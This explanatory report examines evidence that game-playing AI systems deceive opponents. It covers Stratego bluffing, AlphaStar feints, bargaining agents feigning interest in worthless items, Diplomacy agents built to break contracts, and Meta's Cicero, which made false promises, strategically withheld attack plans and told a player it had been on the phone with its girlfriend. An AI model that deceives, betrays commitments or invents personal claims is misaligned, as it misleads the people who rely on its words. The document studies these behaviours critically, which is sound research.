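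The Stratego program Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player ever, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. It cost less than $8,000 to train, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Like DeepNash, it learned by self-play. During a match, it also uses a second network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces, then simulates its candidate moves against many of these predictions before choosing a move.

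Sokota and colleagues describe bluffing only through the impressions of people who played against Ataraxos or watched it play. They said that it makes some bluffs less often than people do, and makes others that people consider far too risky. They also found its pieces unusually hard to identify from their movements. The paper gives no examples or counts of bluffs, but the researchers have published records of all 20 games against Niemeijer, which others could check for bluffs.

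The match offers some evidence that the program's misleading moves were well balanced. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he had three weeks to find a weakness. If Ataraxos had usually chased with weak pieces, or almost never done so, a player of his strength could have exploited the habit. Sokota and colleagues also found that policies that lost their randomness too quickly during training often became easy to exploit.

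### StarCraft II: a feint with one source

StarCraft II seems well suited to feints. Players command armies in real time and see only the parts of the map near their own units, a restriction known as the fog of war. A player who sees an enemy force approaching one base has to decide whether the main attack is coming there or somewhere out of sight.

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which Oriol Vinyals and colleagues published in Nature in October 2019, explains that DeepMind's AlphaStar receives a list of only the units it can currently observe, with their attributes. It learned first from human games and then by reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for winning against a league of other agents in training.

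Park and colleagues claim in their survey *AI Deception* that AlphaStar learned to feint, sending forces to an area as a distraction without intending to attack there. They write that the program's game data demonstrate this, but they do not identify a particular game or say how many times AlphaStar feinted. Their only reference for the claim is a 2019 Vox article by Kelsey Piper, *StarCraft is a deep, complicated war strategy game*, which reported on DeepMind's first public demonstration of the program in January of that year.

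Park and colleagues then say that this ability helped AlphaStar defeat 99.8% of active human players, a figure they take from the October paper. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, calls the January version preliminary and says that the October version played the full game without restrictions. The report of feinting and the 99.8% figure therefore describe different versions, and neither source links the feints to the wins.

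AlphaStar could plausibly have learned to feint, since the game rewards it and the human players it imitated do it. But an army that marches toward a base and turns back may have met more defenders than expected. Good evidence would be a large set of replays in which AlphaStar showed a force in one place, the opponent moved defenders there, and the main attack landed elsewhere, more often than ordinary retreats would produce. It would also help to test whether agents trained without the fog of war still do this, since an opponent who can see the whole map has no reason to fall for a decoy.

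AlphaStar's strength is much better documented than its feints. Garisto (2019) reports that it won 61 of 90 games against high-ranking players, although one outside researcher thought it was still vulnerable to unfamiliar strategies. Feints might be easier to study in newer programs. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes an agent for a simpler real-time war game with hidden information, trained by plain self-play with a reward only for winning or losing. The agent beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. If an agent trained this way feinted, imitation of human players would be a much less likely explanation.

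### Bargaining: asking for the books to get the hats

Bargaining agents can mislead with words as well as moves. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) describes a Facebook experiment that trained agents to divide a few books, hats and balls with a partner by exchanging typed messages in English. Each side sees the items and how much it values them, but not how much the other side does. The items are worth a total of 10 to each side, and every item is worth something to at least one of them. If the two sides agree on a division, each scores the value of what it gets; otherwise both score zero.

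Lewis and colleagues trained their agent in two stages. They first collected 5,808 negotiations between paid workers and trained a network to predict the conversations word by word, given one side's values. The resulting agent wrote fluent messages but compromised too easily, because it had learned to imitate how people talked, not to score points.

In the second stage, the agent negotiated with a frozen copy of the imitation model. If a conversation ended with a score above the agent's running average, training made the words it had used more likely, and if the score was below average, less likely. For a word at position t in a conversation of length T, the size of the adjustment depended on

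0.95^(T − t) × (score − average score),

so words near the end of the conversation counted most. The partner stayed frozen because when both agents learned at once, their messages drifted away from human language. For the same reason, the researchers returned to imitation training for one update after every four of reinforcement learning.

The strongest agents also planned ahead. Before sending a message, each drafted ten candidates, simulated the rest of the conversation five times for each candidate, and sent the one with the best average result. Lewis and colleagues note that this can favor deception. The people in their data were generally honest, so an agent that only imitates them will rarely produce a deceptive message, but an agent that plans ahead may choose one because it led to a better result in simulation.

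They give an example with four books, two hats and a ball.

| Item | Number | Value of each to the agent | Value of each to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Hat | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Ball | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The agent first offered the person the ball in exchange for everything else. The person refused and said the ball would give them nothing, although it was worth 2 points to them. The agent then asked for just the hats and offered the rest, and the person accepted. The agent scored 2 × 5 = 10, the maximum, and the person scored 4 × 1 + 2 = 6.

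The agent lost nothing by giving up the books, but the person could not know that, and the second offer looked like a real concession because it raised their score from 2 to 6. If they had known that the agent valued only the hats, they might have held out for one. With one hat each, the person would have scored 8 and the agent 5, so the false impression may have gained the agent as much as five points. Neither message was a lie, since the first was only an offer and in the second the agent asked for what it did need.

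Lewis and colleagues report numerous cases in which their agents showed interest in a worthless item and later conceded it. They conclude that the agents learned to deceive without anyone designing them to. But they do not count the cases or check whether the imitation model did the same thing as often.

Simply demanding as much as possible could also produce this pattern. An agent loses nothing by demanding worthless items, and the reinforcement-trained agents did tend to demand a lot and repeat themselves. Such an agent would often ask for the books and drop them later, even if this had no effect on the other side. Comparing the deals that followed openings with and without worthless items would help separate the two explanations. Park and colleagues describe the tactic as a plan to feign interest in order to concede later, which is more than the published evidence shows. The planning step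 makes their reading more plausible, though, because it picks each message based on the simulated partner's replies.

The agents also often opened a message with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counteroffer, which annoyed their human partners. In the human data, messages that start this way usually come at the end of a negotiation, and partners seldom bargain any further. Lewis and colleagues suggest that the agents had learned this pattern and used these openings to get new terms accepted.

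It is also unclear whether the aggressive tactics helped against people. The agent with both reinforcement learning and planning averaged 8.3 points to the imitation agent's 4.2. Against people, it averaged 4.6 to their 4.2, counting failed negotiations as zero. The imitation agent averaged 4.7 against people, who scored 5.8. Training for points therefore lowered the other side's score without raising the agent's own. The agent averaged 8.0 points when it reached a deal with a person, but it did so only 57% of the time, compared with 77% for the imitation agent. People often preferred to walk away with nothing, and the agent had little chance to learn this from its simulated partner.

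### Diplomacy: what a broken contract earns

Both sides in Lewis's bargaining task have to honor their deal, but Diplomacy players can agree on one thing and order another. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, measured how much a player gains by breaking agreements this way, using agents that exchange formal contracts instead of sentences.

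The agents share a neural network that learned from human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. It takes the whole board as input, suggests orders, and estimates each player's chance of winning. The researchers froze this network and wrote the negotiation procedures that use it. They tried two kinds of contract, each lasting a single turn.

In the simpler kind, two players can agree to peace, meaning neither will move into the other's provinces or supply centers. An agent simulates the next turn with and without the agreement, and proposes peace if the agreement raises its chance of winning. The agreement takes effect only if both players propose it.

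The other kind spells out every order that both players will give. Each agent proposes one such contract to each other player and then chooses a single contract from all those it has made or received. Two players have a deal only if they choose the same one. To find proposals that the other side is likely to accept, the agents look for the contract with the highest value of

(my gain over no deal) × (your gain over no deal).

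The Nash bargaining solution, a standard formula for a fair compromise, selects the contract with the largest product of the two players' gains. Suppose one contract would raise France's chance of winning by 5 percentage points and England's by 1, while another would raise both by 3. The products are 5 and 9, so France proposes the second contract, even though it would gain more from the first.

When contracts were binding, agents that could make detailed contracts won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not communicate. For peace contracts, the largest advantage was 56%.

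Kramár and colleagues then let some agents break their contracts. A Simple Deviator negotiates like the other agents but chooses its orders as if it had never agreed to anything. A Conditional Deviator looks for its best orders assuming that its partner will keep the contract, and breaks the contract whenever doing so appears to improve its chances, even slightly. A detailed contract is especially useful to a Conditional Deviator because it specifies exactly what the partner is about to do.

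Even Simple Deviators clearly outperformed the agents that kept their agreements, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as those agents. A single deviator that won three times as often as each of six honest opponents would win a third of all games, compared with one in seven if all the players were equally strong.

These contracts resemble France's sincere promise about the English Channel. During negotiation, a deviator evaluates each contract as though both sides will keep it, and it decides whether to break the contract only when choosing its orders. Its conduct therefore fits Park's behavioral definition of deception much better than the intent-based one.

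The researchers tested two defenses. Binary Negotiators refuse all further contracts with a player who has broken one with them. This greatly reduced the deviators' advantage and in some cases reversed it. Sanctioning Agents go further and try to harm the offender for the rest of the game. They stop maximizing their own chance of winning and instead maximize

(own chance of winning) − (deviator's chance of winning).

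Suppose one set of orders would give a Sanctioning Agent a 20% chance of winning and the deviator 30%, while another would give them 18% and 20%. The agent normally chooses the first. After the deviator breaks a contract, the agent chooses the second, accepting a drop of 2 percentage points in its own chance to lower the deviator's by 10. When most players were Sanctioning Agents, Conditional Deviators won much less often than Sanctioning Agents did.

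A deviator that breaks contracts for any small gain provokes this punishment early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore built a Learned Deviator, which keeps its contracts until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and its partners are too weak to retaliate much. They tested many combinations of these two thresholds against six Sanctioning Agents, playing over 40,000 games for each combination, and kept the most successful one.

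The best version honored 99.8% of its peace contracts and 99.7% of its detailed ones. When it broke a peace contract, it did so on turn 82 on average, in games that averaged 101 turns. It won 53% of the games in which it broke one, but that figure exaggerates the value of betrayal, because the agent waited for positions where it had a lot to gain and little risk. Over all games, it won only 1.7% more often than a Sanctioning Agent with peace contracts and 1.0% more often with detailed ones. In a seven-player game, even the 1.7% advantage adds only about a quarter of a percentage point to the win rate.

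Human Diplomacy players sometimes do the same, keeping their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest this may be because the game's design makes betrayal profitable when the victim can no longer respond.

These are the most precise numbers for any of the four systems, but they measure how much agents gain by betrayal and don't show that agents discover it unprompted. The researchers wrote the rules for breaking contracts, and the search over thresholds only determined when the Learned Deviator would use them. The underlying network did not change.

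The honesty that sanctions produced might also not last if the agents kept learning. They might stop punishing deviators, because doing so hurts the punisher's own results, and they might start breaking contracts, because betrayal still brought a slight advantage. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of Sanctioning Agents is close to an equilibrium but not at one. They suggest having the same agents play each other over many games, so that a betrayal late in one game could still hurt the deviator in the next.

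## How Cicero was built to be honest, and where it could still mislead

Cicero, which Meta announced in November 2022, plays the full game of Diplomacy and negotiates with people in ordinary English, whereas the contract-making agents could agree only to peace or to a list of orders. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero's average score was more than double that of its human opponents.

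*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues) describes Cicero's two main parts, a planning module that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages based on them. Most of Meta's measures to keep Cicero honest concern the connection between the two. They make it hard for Cicero to announce a plan it does not have, but its partners can still form false beliefs in other ways.

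### One turn of play

Suppose Cicero, playing as France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would do better to end. It has just proposed a truce that would free England to deal with Russia and France to deal with Italy.

1. Cicero reads the board, the recent moves and its conversations, and predicts what every player will do. A model trained on human games supplies the first guess.
2. A planning algorithm shifts these predictions toward moves that would benefit the player making them. Cicero then picks its own moves as the best response.
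3. Cicero combines its planned moves with moves it would like England to make, and adds a forecast for the next turn. Bakhtin and colleagues call this combination an "intent."
4. The language model writes candidate messages based on the intent, the board and the conversation.
5. Filters discard candidates that look like nonsense, contradict the intent or would cost Cicero too much.
6. Cicero sends one of the remaining messages. It plans again whenever it sends or receives a message.
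7. When time runs out, Cicero plays its most recent plan.

Cicero's plan depends heavily on England's reply. If England agrees to leave the English Channel provided that France pulls its fleet back, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will leave, and withdraws the fleet. If England answers that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack and attacks Edinburgh with the fleet. If England also asks France to give up Kiel and Holland, Cicero withdraws the fleet but keeps its armies in place because moving them would leave it too exposed.

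### Why self-play was not enough

Self-play can make a program unbeatable at a two-player zero-sum game, but Diplomacy players need allies, and copies of a program playing each other can settle on conventions that no human ally shares. Bakhtin and colleagues had already seen this in Diplomacy without messages, where an algorithm that was superhuman at a two-player version did poorly in games with several people because it did not behave as potential allies expected. In games with messages, self-play can also make the program's language drift away from human language, as happened with Facebook's bargaining agents.

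Meta had records of 125,261 games from the site webDiplomacy.net, including almost 13 million messages from the 40,408 games with conversations. A model trained to imitate these players by predicting their moves learns which messages and moves go together, but not which cause which. Meta AI's *CICERO* (2022) gives the example of a player who writes, "I'm glad we agreed that you will move your unit out of Paris!" In the records, such messages usually follow a real agreement, so an imitation model may move the unit even if nobody agreed to it. In one test, an imitation model playing England gave a 94% chance that England would send an army to Norway. Russia then thanked England for agreeing to send the army to Belgium, though England had never agreed to this, and the model gave an 85% chance to Belgium.

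Cicero combines the two approaches with an algorithm called piKL. For each player i, piKL looks for the policy π_i that maximizes

U_i = u_i(π_i, π_−i) − λ D_KL(π_i ‖ τ_i).

The first term is the player's expected value when the others follow their policies, π_−i. The anchor policy, τ_i, is the imitation model's prediction of what a person would do in this position after this conversation. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the player's policy departs from the anchor, and λ sets how heavily that departure is penalized. The anchor works like DeepNash's reference policies, except that it comes from human play.

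The algorithm goes through many passes. On each one, it gives an action a a probability proportional to

τ_i(a) × exp(Q_i(a)/λ),

where Q_i(a) is the action's expected value against the policies from earlier passes. It then averages this result with the earlier ones.

To illustrate λ with invented numbers, suppose people in England's position keep a truce 80% of the time and attack 20% of the time, and an attack would raise England's expected score by 0.02. Scores add up to 1 across the seven players, so the average is about 0.14. With λ at 0.3, piKL predicts an attack 21% of the time, almost the same as the imitation model's 20%. With λ at 0.01, the prediction rises to 65%, and at 0.001 an attack is practically certain. There is no way to know how closely a given opponent follows human habits, so Cicero plans for a mixture of six λ values, which normally run from 0.001 to 0.3.

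When choosing its own moves, Cicero uses a λ of only 0.003 and picks the action with the highest value of

expected score + 0.003 × log τ(a).

This formula gives a rough penalty for breaking a promise. If a conversation leads the imitation model to assign 99 times as much probability to Cicero keeping a promise as to breaking it, the penalty for breaking it is 0.003 × log 99, or about 0.014. Cicero will therefore break the promise if doing so adds more than 1.4 percentage points to its expected score, which is about a tenth of an average player's share. That is a modest threshold, though higher than that of Kramár's Conditional Deviators, which broke contracts for any gain.

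The expected scores reflect little of the damage a broken promise does to trust. They come from a value function, a neural network that estimates each player's final score from the board and recent moves. It learned through self-play, which piKL kept close to human play. Noam Brown, a member of the team, wrote through its Reddit account, MetaAI_Official, that programs trained purely by self-play had failed to anticipate human reactions such as retaliation. Cicero's value function may capture some of the harm Cicero suffers from angering a neighbor. But its input doesn't include messages, so it can't distinguish an attack that breaks a promise from one that doesn't.

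Cicero's language model, unlike Facebook's bargaining agents, was never rewarded for good results, because simulating conversations during self-play would have required too much computation. If Cicero's messages mislead people in ways that help it win, the cause must be the human messages it learned from or the planning and filtering during play.

### Tying messages to plans

To learn to write messages that fit a plan, the language model needed examples of messages paired with plans. Simply pairing each human message with the orders its sender later gave would have produced some mismatches, because some players lied and others changed their minds after writing. If a player promised not to attack and then attacked, for example, a reassuring message would have been paired with a plan to attack.

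Meta trained a separate "intent model" to infer a player's plan from the conversation. To keep it from learning from liars, Bakhtin and colleagues used a language model to estimate, for every turn in the records, how likely it was that somebody would open the next turn with a complaint such as "you lied to me last turn." They removed the 5% of turns with the highest scores. When labeling a message, they also cut off the conversation at that message and added a line from each player confirming the orders, so that the intent model would treat the plan as settled.

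They tested the labels on 194 messages they had matched with orders by hand. A basic version of the model included the right orders 77% of the time. Starting from a model already trained on Diplomacy conversations raised this to 87%, the added confirmations raised it to 93%, and removing the suspected lies raised it to 97%.

These figures measure how well the labels match what the messages say, whether or not the senders were honest. Liars' messages could therefore stay in the language model's training data. A false promise not to attack was labeled with a plan not to attack, so the language model learned to write such promises when given a peaceful plan. During games, the planning module supplies the plan. Brown wrote on Reddit that Cicero always gives the language model the action it really intends to take.

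Diplomacy experts judged the unfiltered messages in 126 test situations. They rated 93% of Cicero's messages consistent with its plan, compared with 83% for a model given the board but no plan and 76% for one given only the conversation. The experts had co-authored the paper but did not know which model had produced each message.

The method works less well when Cicero plans to attack the person it is talking to, which is when honesty matters most. People rarely tell their neighbors about a coming attack, so the training data contained few messages labeled with such a plan, and the language model has little to imitate.

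It is also uncertain whether honesty made Cicero stronger. Popular Science's *Meta’s new AI can use deceit to conquer a board game world* reports that early versions deceived people more openly and did quite poorly, and that performance improved after the team added filters. The team's published simulations do not show this benefit. Against six imitation agents, Cicero scored 32.0% with its intents and filters and 35.5% without them. Against six copies of the full Cicero, the version without intents and filters did about as well as the copies. But these games are a poor test of trust, because the imitation agents responded mostly to how many messages they received, whatever the messages said. The team did not test a version without intents against human players.

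### What the filters remove

The largest filter detects nonsense, mainly mistakes such as references to impossible moves. It consists of 16 classifiers trained to tell human messages from corrupted ones, in which, for example, "Paris" had been changed to "Picardy." In the league games, it rejected 53% of the messages it checked.

Another filter checks whether a message fits the plan. It estimates how likely Cicero's planned moves are, given the conversation with and without the new message, and rejects the message if it lowers that probability by more than half a percentage point. If Cicero plans to enter the Channel, this should block a promise to stay out. In a test set that included 20 messages contradicting the plan, the filter caught 65% of them and also rejected 24% of the other messages. This suggests that around a third of contradictions get through, though 20 examples give only a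 rough estimate. The filters can also miss contradictions between messages. In a test game, Cicero asked Italy to move an army to Venice and later objected to the move.

The filter most relevant to deception blocks messages that would lower Cicero's expected score by giving away its plans. Because the language model receives Cicero's real plan, it may tell opponents where Cicero will attack. Bakhtin and colleagues compare this to announcing "rock" in rock-paper-scissors. Cicero takes eight candidate messages, predicts how the recipient would play after reading each one, and calculates how well its planned moves would do against that response. If the best and worst messages differ by at least 0.007 in expected score, or by a factor of at least 1.1, Cicero drops the worst three and picks one of the other five at random. The team set these thresholds so that the filter would apply about 15%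 of the time. When Diplomacy experts compared kept messages with dropped ones and had a preference, they chose the kept message 62% of the time.

Suppose Cicero plans to move into the Channel against England. A message mentioning the move would prompt England to defend, so the value filter will probably drop it. The filter that checks messages against the plan should drop a denial. The messages most likely to pass both filters are about something else, such as Russia.

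By Sobel's definition, this can be deception, because Cicero could have sent another message that left England with more accurate beliefs. The filter also comes closer than anything in Pluribus to representing misleading someone as a way to win, because it predicts how a message will change the recipient's behavior and rejects messages whose effects are bad for Cicero. But it removes only the worst few of eight messages, all of which the language model wrote from Cicero's real plan. It does not look for the most misleading message available.

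### Misleading messages that serve winning

Cicero can mislead a partner by changing its plan after a sincere promise, and the promise itself can make this more likely. Once England has agreed to a truce, Cicero predicts that England will move its forces away, which can make an attack there look more profitable. Cicero may not have foreseen this when it made the promise. The planning algorithm reduces the risk somewhat because it also considers that England might not trust the truce, and in the example above Cicero kept its word. But Cicero will still plan to attack if the gain is large enough.

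Nothing in the system makes Cicero tell England when its plan changes, because the separate model that determines whether to message each player does not receive Cicero's plans. If Cicero does message England again, the language model will receive the new plan, but the value filter may remove any message that reveals it.

Andrew Goff, a Diplomacy expert on the team, wrote on Reddit that Cicero only ever "lied" by accident, because it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later. Under Ward's definition, promises like these are not deceptive, and neither was France's in the earlier example of the Channel. The blog post *we need to talk about cicero* objects that this consistency is too short-lived to matter much, because a series of messages can mislead someone even if each was true to the plan of the moment. The objection is strong when Cicero changes plans because its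 partner has relied on the old one. Cicero makes such changes in pursuit of a higher score, and it can make them again whenever trust leaves a partner exposed.

Some mismatches between Cicero's messages and moves arose simply because it ran on several computers that worked independently. To keep up with five-minute turns, Meta used a separate computer for the conversation with each player and another to update Cicero's orders. A new message from Germany did not interrupt the computer writing to England, so a message to England could reflect a plan that Cicero was already abandoning.

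Selective disclosure more directly helps Cicero win. Cicero predicts each player's moves using only its conversation with that player. If it arranges with Germany to attack England, it assumes in its planning that England doesn't know. It needs this assumption to play well, because otherwise it would expect England to defend against an attack England hadn't heard about. Cicero's plans therefore take advantage of what other players don't know, and the value filter helps keep them from finding out. Brown acknowledged on Reddit that Cicero "might strategically withhold details" from a player it has decided to attack.

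Cicero can also steer a partner through the moves it proposes. It considers only moves that are at least a tenth as likely as the most likely one, both as predicted by the planning algorithm and under a model of human proposals. From these, it proposes the move with the highest expected score for itself. Suppose one move on the list would add 3 points to England's expected score and 1 to Cicero's, while another would add 1 to England's and 3 to Cicero's. Cicero would suggest the second over the first. Kramár's agents, which looked for the largest product of the two gains, would have rated the two moves equally.

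A suggestion like this isn't a lie, and England may benefit from following it. It misleads England if the message presents the move as the best one for England, or if England assumes that an ally would recommend England's best move. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) used Cicero's value function to help detect deceptive proposals by estimating what each side could gain from different moves. Cicero did not run this kind of test on its own proposals.

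All three routes raise Cicero's expected score, but that doesn't prove they won it many games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero could lose some of its ability to communicate without playing worse. Jonathan May, a researcher quoted in USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024), credits its success mainly to its skill at choosing moves.

### Misleading messages that come from imitating people

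Cicero may say nothing to a player it is about to attack. The model that controls whether it sends a message was trained on the timing of human messages, and people planning an attack may well go quiet. That model's input includes the board and the conversation but not Cicero's plan, so it can't withhold a message to hide a particular attack.

The team thought that Cicero would send too few messages if it only imitated human timing, so they added two rules. Cicero tries to write to everyone at the start of each turn in the first two game years. After that, it also writes to a player if its initial plan has the two of them supporting each other or attacking a common enemy. No similar rule covers a player whom Cicero plans to attack, so that player is less likely to hear from it. This silence helps Cicero win, but it is a side effect of imitation and of rules meant to improve cooperation.

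Cicero's messages about future turns are less closely tied to its plans, because its planning algorithm chooses moves only for the current turn. To save time, Cicero fills in the rest of the intent, up to the next round of moves, with an imitation model's prediction of what a person would probably plan. If Cicero offers to help England take Denmark next spring, the offer reflects what human players tend to say in that position. Cicero has not checked whether keeping the promise would be to its advantage, and it will plan from scratch when spring comes. The offer is not a lie, because Cicero has no contrary plan when it makes it, but it is not a sincere commitment either, and an ally who relies on it may be badly mistaken. Such promises can win Cicero goodwill, but Cicero does not choose them for that purpose, except when the value filter favors one for its effect on the current turn.

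The clearest by-products of imitation are invented personal details. People chat during games about their lives, internet connections and other games, and the language model learned to do the same. Cicero has no life outside the game, so these remarks are false. Bakhtin and colleagues blocked about 100 words and phrases common in them, including "timezone" and "previous game." The filter caught 10 of 1,330 sampled messages, but a list of phrases misses anything nobody thought to include. In one game, Cicero explained an absence by mentioning a girlfriend.

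A remark like that may earn trust by making Cicero seem human, but neither training nor planning rewarded it for seeming human. Meta did have a reason to let players believe they were facing a person, because in an earlier experiment without messages, some people had tried to identify the program so they could attack it. The website told users that it took part in AI research, but Meta waited until the study was over to tell the league's players that Cicero had been in their games.

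## What Cicero did in play: betrayals, lies and measured rates

Cicero played its 40 league games between August 19 and October 13, 2022, against 82 people, and sent 5,277 messages. It scored 25.8% on average, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. Bakhtin and colleagues report that it ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. It also won an eight-game tournament with 21 participants.

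One of Cicero's opponents, Reddit user Specialist-Regret241, did better than Cicero in two games out of three. This player recalled a wide range of skill and nobody from the very top of the game, but later admitted to having forgotten some of the players. Turns lasted five minutes, which left people little time to check Cicero's messages against its moves. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that this is partly why its mistakes in conversation didn't reveal that it was an AI.

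Meta presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. The team's paper described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners," and Meta's project page had a feature headed "Using honesty as a tactic." Mike Lewis, who worked on both Cicero and Facebook's bargaining agents, wrote on Twitter that the team had designed Cicero to "never intentionally backstab" and that all its messages matched what it currently planned to do, though its plans sometimes changed. Vice left out these qualifications and reported that "Cicero does not lie."

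Peter Park, lead author of the survey *AI Deception*, told Courthouse News that such honesty seemed "very suspicious" in a program that did so well at Diplomacy. He and several other researchers searched the game records Meta had released, and their critique of Meta's claims later grew into the survey. In an online summary of the survey, Park, Goldstein and colleagues call those claims false and conclude that Cicero "has learned to systematically deceive other players."

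### Four cases

The survey describes four cases in detail. In each, Cicero may have made a sincere statement and then changed its plan, or its language model may have imitated what people tend to write in that situation. The charge of premeditation requires a third possibility, that Cicero had already planned something else when it made the statement.

In game 438141, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany on a plan to invade the North Sea, off England's coast. Cicero then promised to support England if anyone attacked there. Later it told Germany to go ahead, and said England believed it had France's support. Park and colleagues argue that a change of mind can't explain this, because Cicero promised England support only after planning the attack with Germany.

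That argument is less convincing for Cicero than it would be for a person, because Cicero replans with every message. It could have planned the attack, switched to helping England while the two were talking, and switched back a minute later.

Cicero may also have been imitating players in its training data, some of whom reassured a neighbor they were about to attack. When Cicero writes to England, its language model receives all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with Germany. The promise also applied only if somebody attacked, so it may not have clearly contradicted any particular order Cicero was planning.

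Most likely, Cicero still planned to work with Germany, and its language model imitated a typical human reassurance that the filters failed to remove. If so, the promise was false when Cicero made it, as Park and colleagues say. But they also say Cicero planned ahead to build a fake alliance that would leave its victim undefended. It had no way to do that because, according to Bakhtin and colleagues, it did not model how its messages would affect a relationship over a whole game. At most, its filters could favor a reassuring message over one that would put England on guard that turn.

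Only a record of Cicero's plan when it wrote to England could settle the question. The effect on England is clearer. England held a false belief that Cicero's message had encouraged, and Cicero referred to that belief in its message to Germany.

In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area that both sides promise to stay out of. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. A change of plan explains this well, because Cicero made the agreement before the proposal. Imitation probably contributed too, because players usually expect a demilitarized zone to last several turns and Cicero plans only the current one.

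In another game, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia despite a non-aggression agreement. When the human playing Russia asked why, Cicero replied that, "to be honest," it had expected Russia to take some easy gains from Turkey and then betray Austria.

The attack looks like a changed plan, since Cicero may well have come to predict an attack from Russia. But its excuse, even if it happened to be true, only imitated how people justify a betrayal. Cicero's language model receives the board, the past moves, the conversations and the current plan, but no record of why Cicero chose its earlier moves. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that their system had limited control over how it explained its actions. Like the excuse, the apologies and tactical explanations that, according to Vice, Meta featured in a video about Cicero may have happened to be true, but they were also imitations.

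When a technical failure took Cicero offline for ten minutes, a player asked where it had been, and Cicero answered that it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, a member of the team, posted the exchange on Twitter as a joke. Park and colleagues call the answer a bald-faced lie that may have made the other player trust Cicero more. The answer was false, but imitation fully explains it. Cicero's planning did not involve phone calls or girlfriends, and nothing suggests that Cicero represented the statement as false.

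Two of these four cases come from one game, and the other two had already appeared on Twitter. Park and colleagues say they found many examples in Meta's records, but they give no count, so their survey can't show how often Cicero misled people.

### The team's account

Meta's researchers had responded to the general charge of deception eight months before the survey appeared. In a Reddit discussion on December 8, 2022, one of them, posting as MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero may change its mind but does not intentionally lie to mislead opponents. Andrew Goff, the team's Diplomacy expert, agreed and said that the team could see this.

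The team could inspect the plans behind Cicero's messages, which gives this testimony some weight. But changes of plan are not the whole explanation, because according to the team's own paper, Cicero occasionally sent messages that contradicted its plans.

Goff also argued that lying is bad strategy, telling Vice that the language model had to overcome "the density of human lying in the training data" to become good at the game. Goff said Cicero did better even when it openly told players that it was attacking them, because people who hear the truth about an attack will later believe a promise of peace. If Goff is right, Cicero's false statements came from the human data it was trained on and were not necessary for winning.

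The evidence for this is mixed. Meta's published simulations showed no benefit from the honesty measures, and Kramár's contract-breaking agents did very well until others began to punish them. Betrayal was also less risky in the league than among regular opponents, because players couldn't see one another's usernames and a reputation for treachery wouldn't follow anyone into the next game. Noam Brown wrote in the same Reddit discussion, again through MetaAI_Official, that Cicero always tries to maximize its own score, apart from a penalty for playing unlike a human. Keeping promises was therefore never a goal in itself.

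### How often Cicero broke its word

For *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 new games to measure how Cicero communicates. Each game had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero filled the remaining seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. Turns lasted ten minutes. The researchers told the players in advance that they would face a program.

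Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It would have won about 14 if all players had been equally strong, because it held most of the seats. Its advantage depended heavily on the country it played. As Austria, it finished with an average of 7.9 supply centers, compared with 1.0 for human players. As Italy, it averaged 4.1, compared with 3.9 for human players.

Players marked each message they sent as true, neutral or a lie, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also entered their planned moves before negotiations began, so the researchers could see whether a conversation changed those plans. For Cicero, the researchers recorded the plans it generated internally.

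To find broken commitments, Wongkamjan and colleagues trained a program to translate messages into a structured form that shows which unit will do what. The program counted a broken commitment when a player promised a move, or agreed to another player's request for one, but left it out of their final orders. The researchers counted persuasion as successful when a player's final orders included a suggested move that had not been in the original plan.

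| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Messages the recipient suspected | Successful persuasion attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero to human | 0.76% | 14.4% | 10.9% |
| Human to human | 1.5% | 7.1% | 21.1% |
| Human to Cicero | 1.2% | — | 8.6% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | — | 7.0% |

Cicero broke commitments to people about half as often per message as people did to one another. But Cicero also wrote more messages, and many of them contained no promises. The gap is smaller when measured per relationship. The seating numbers imply 262 to 282 relationships between a Cicero copy and a particular person in the same game, so Cicero's 53 broken commitments come to about 19 or 20 per 100 relationships. By the same calculation, people broke 23 to 27 commitments per 100 relationships with other people.

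In a check of about 4,800 messages, the detector flagged 39 and missed another 8. Experts confirmed 20 of the 39. Its precision (the share of its flags that were correct) was 0.51, and its recall (the share of real cases that it found) was 0.71. Adjusting for both kinds of error would lower Cicero's rate to about 0.55% and the human rate to about 1.1%. This assumes that the detector works equally well on Cicero's messages and on people's, which the study did not test.

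The method also misses some kinds of broken promise entirely. It looks for specific moves, so it can't detect the betrayal of a general alliance, and it checks only as far back as the previous message. It might have caught the broken demilitarized zone in Park's survey, but probably not the broken non-aggression agreement with Russia, and certainly not Cicero's lie about a girlfriend.

Broken commitments are also a poor measure of lying. In a sample from four games, experts found 16 broken commitments by people, and the senders had marked only 3 of those messages as lies. Another 72 messages that senders marked as lies contained no broken commitment. People often meant their promises and changed their minds later, as Meta says Cicero does, and many of their lies were about relationships rather than moves. Cicero couldn't mark its own messages, so the study has no comparable count of its lies.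 The researchers used Cicero's recorded plans to measure persuasion, but comparing those plans with its messages would test more directly whether it lied.

### Suspicion and persuasion

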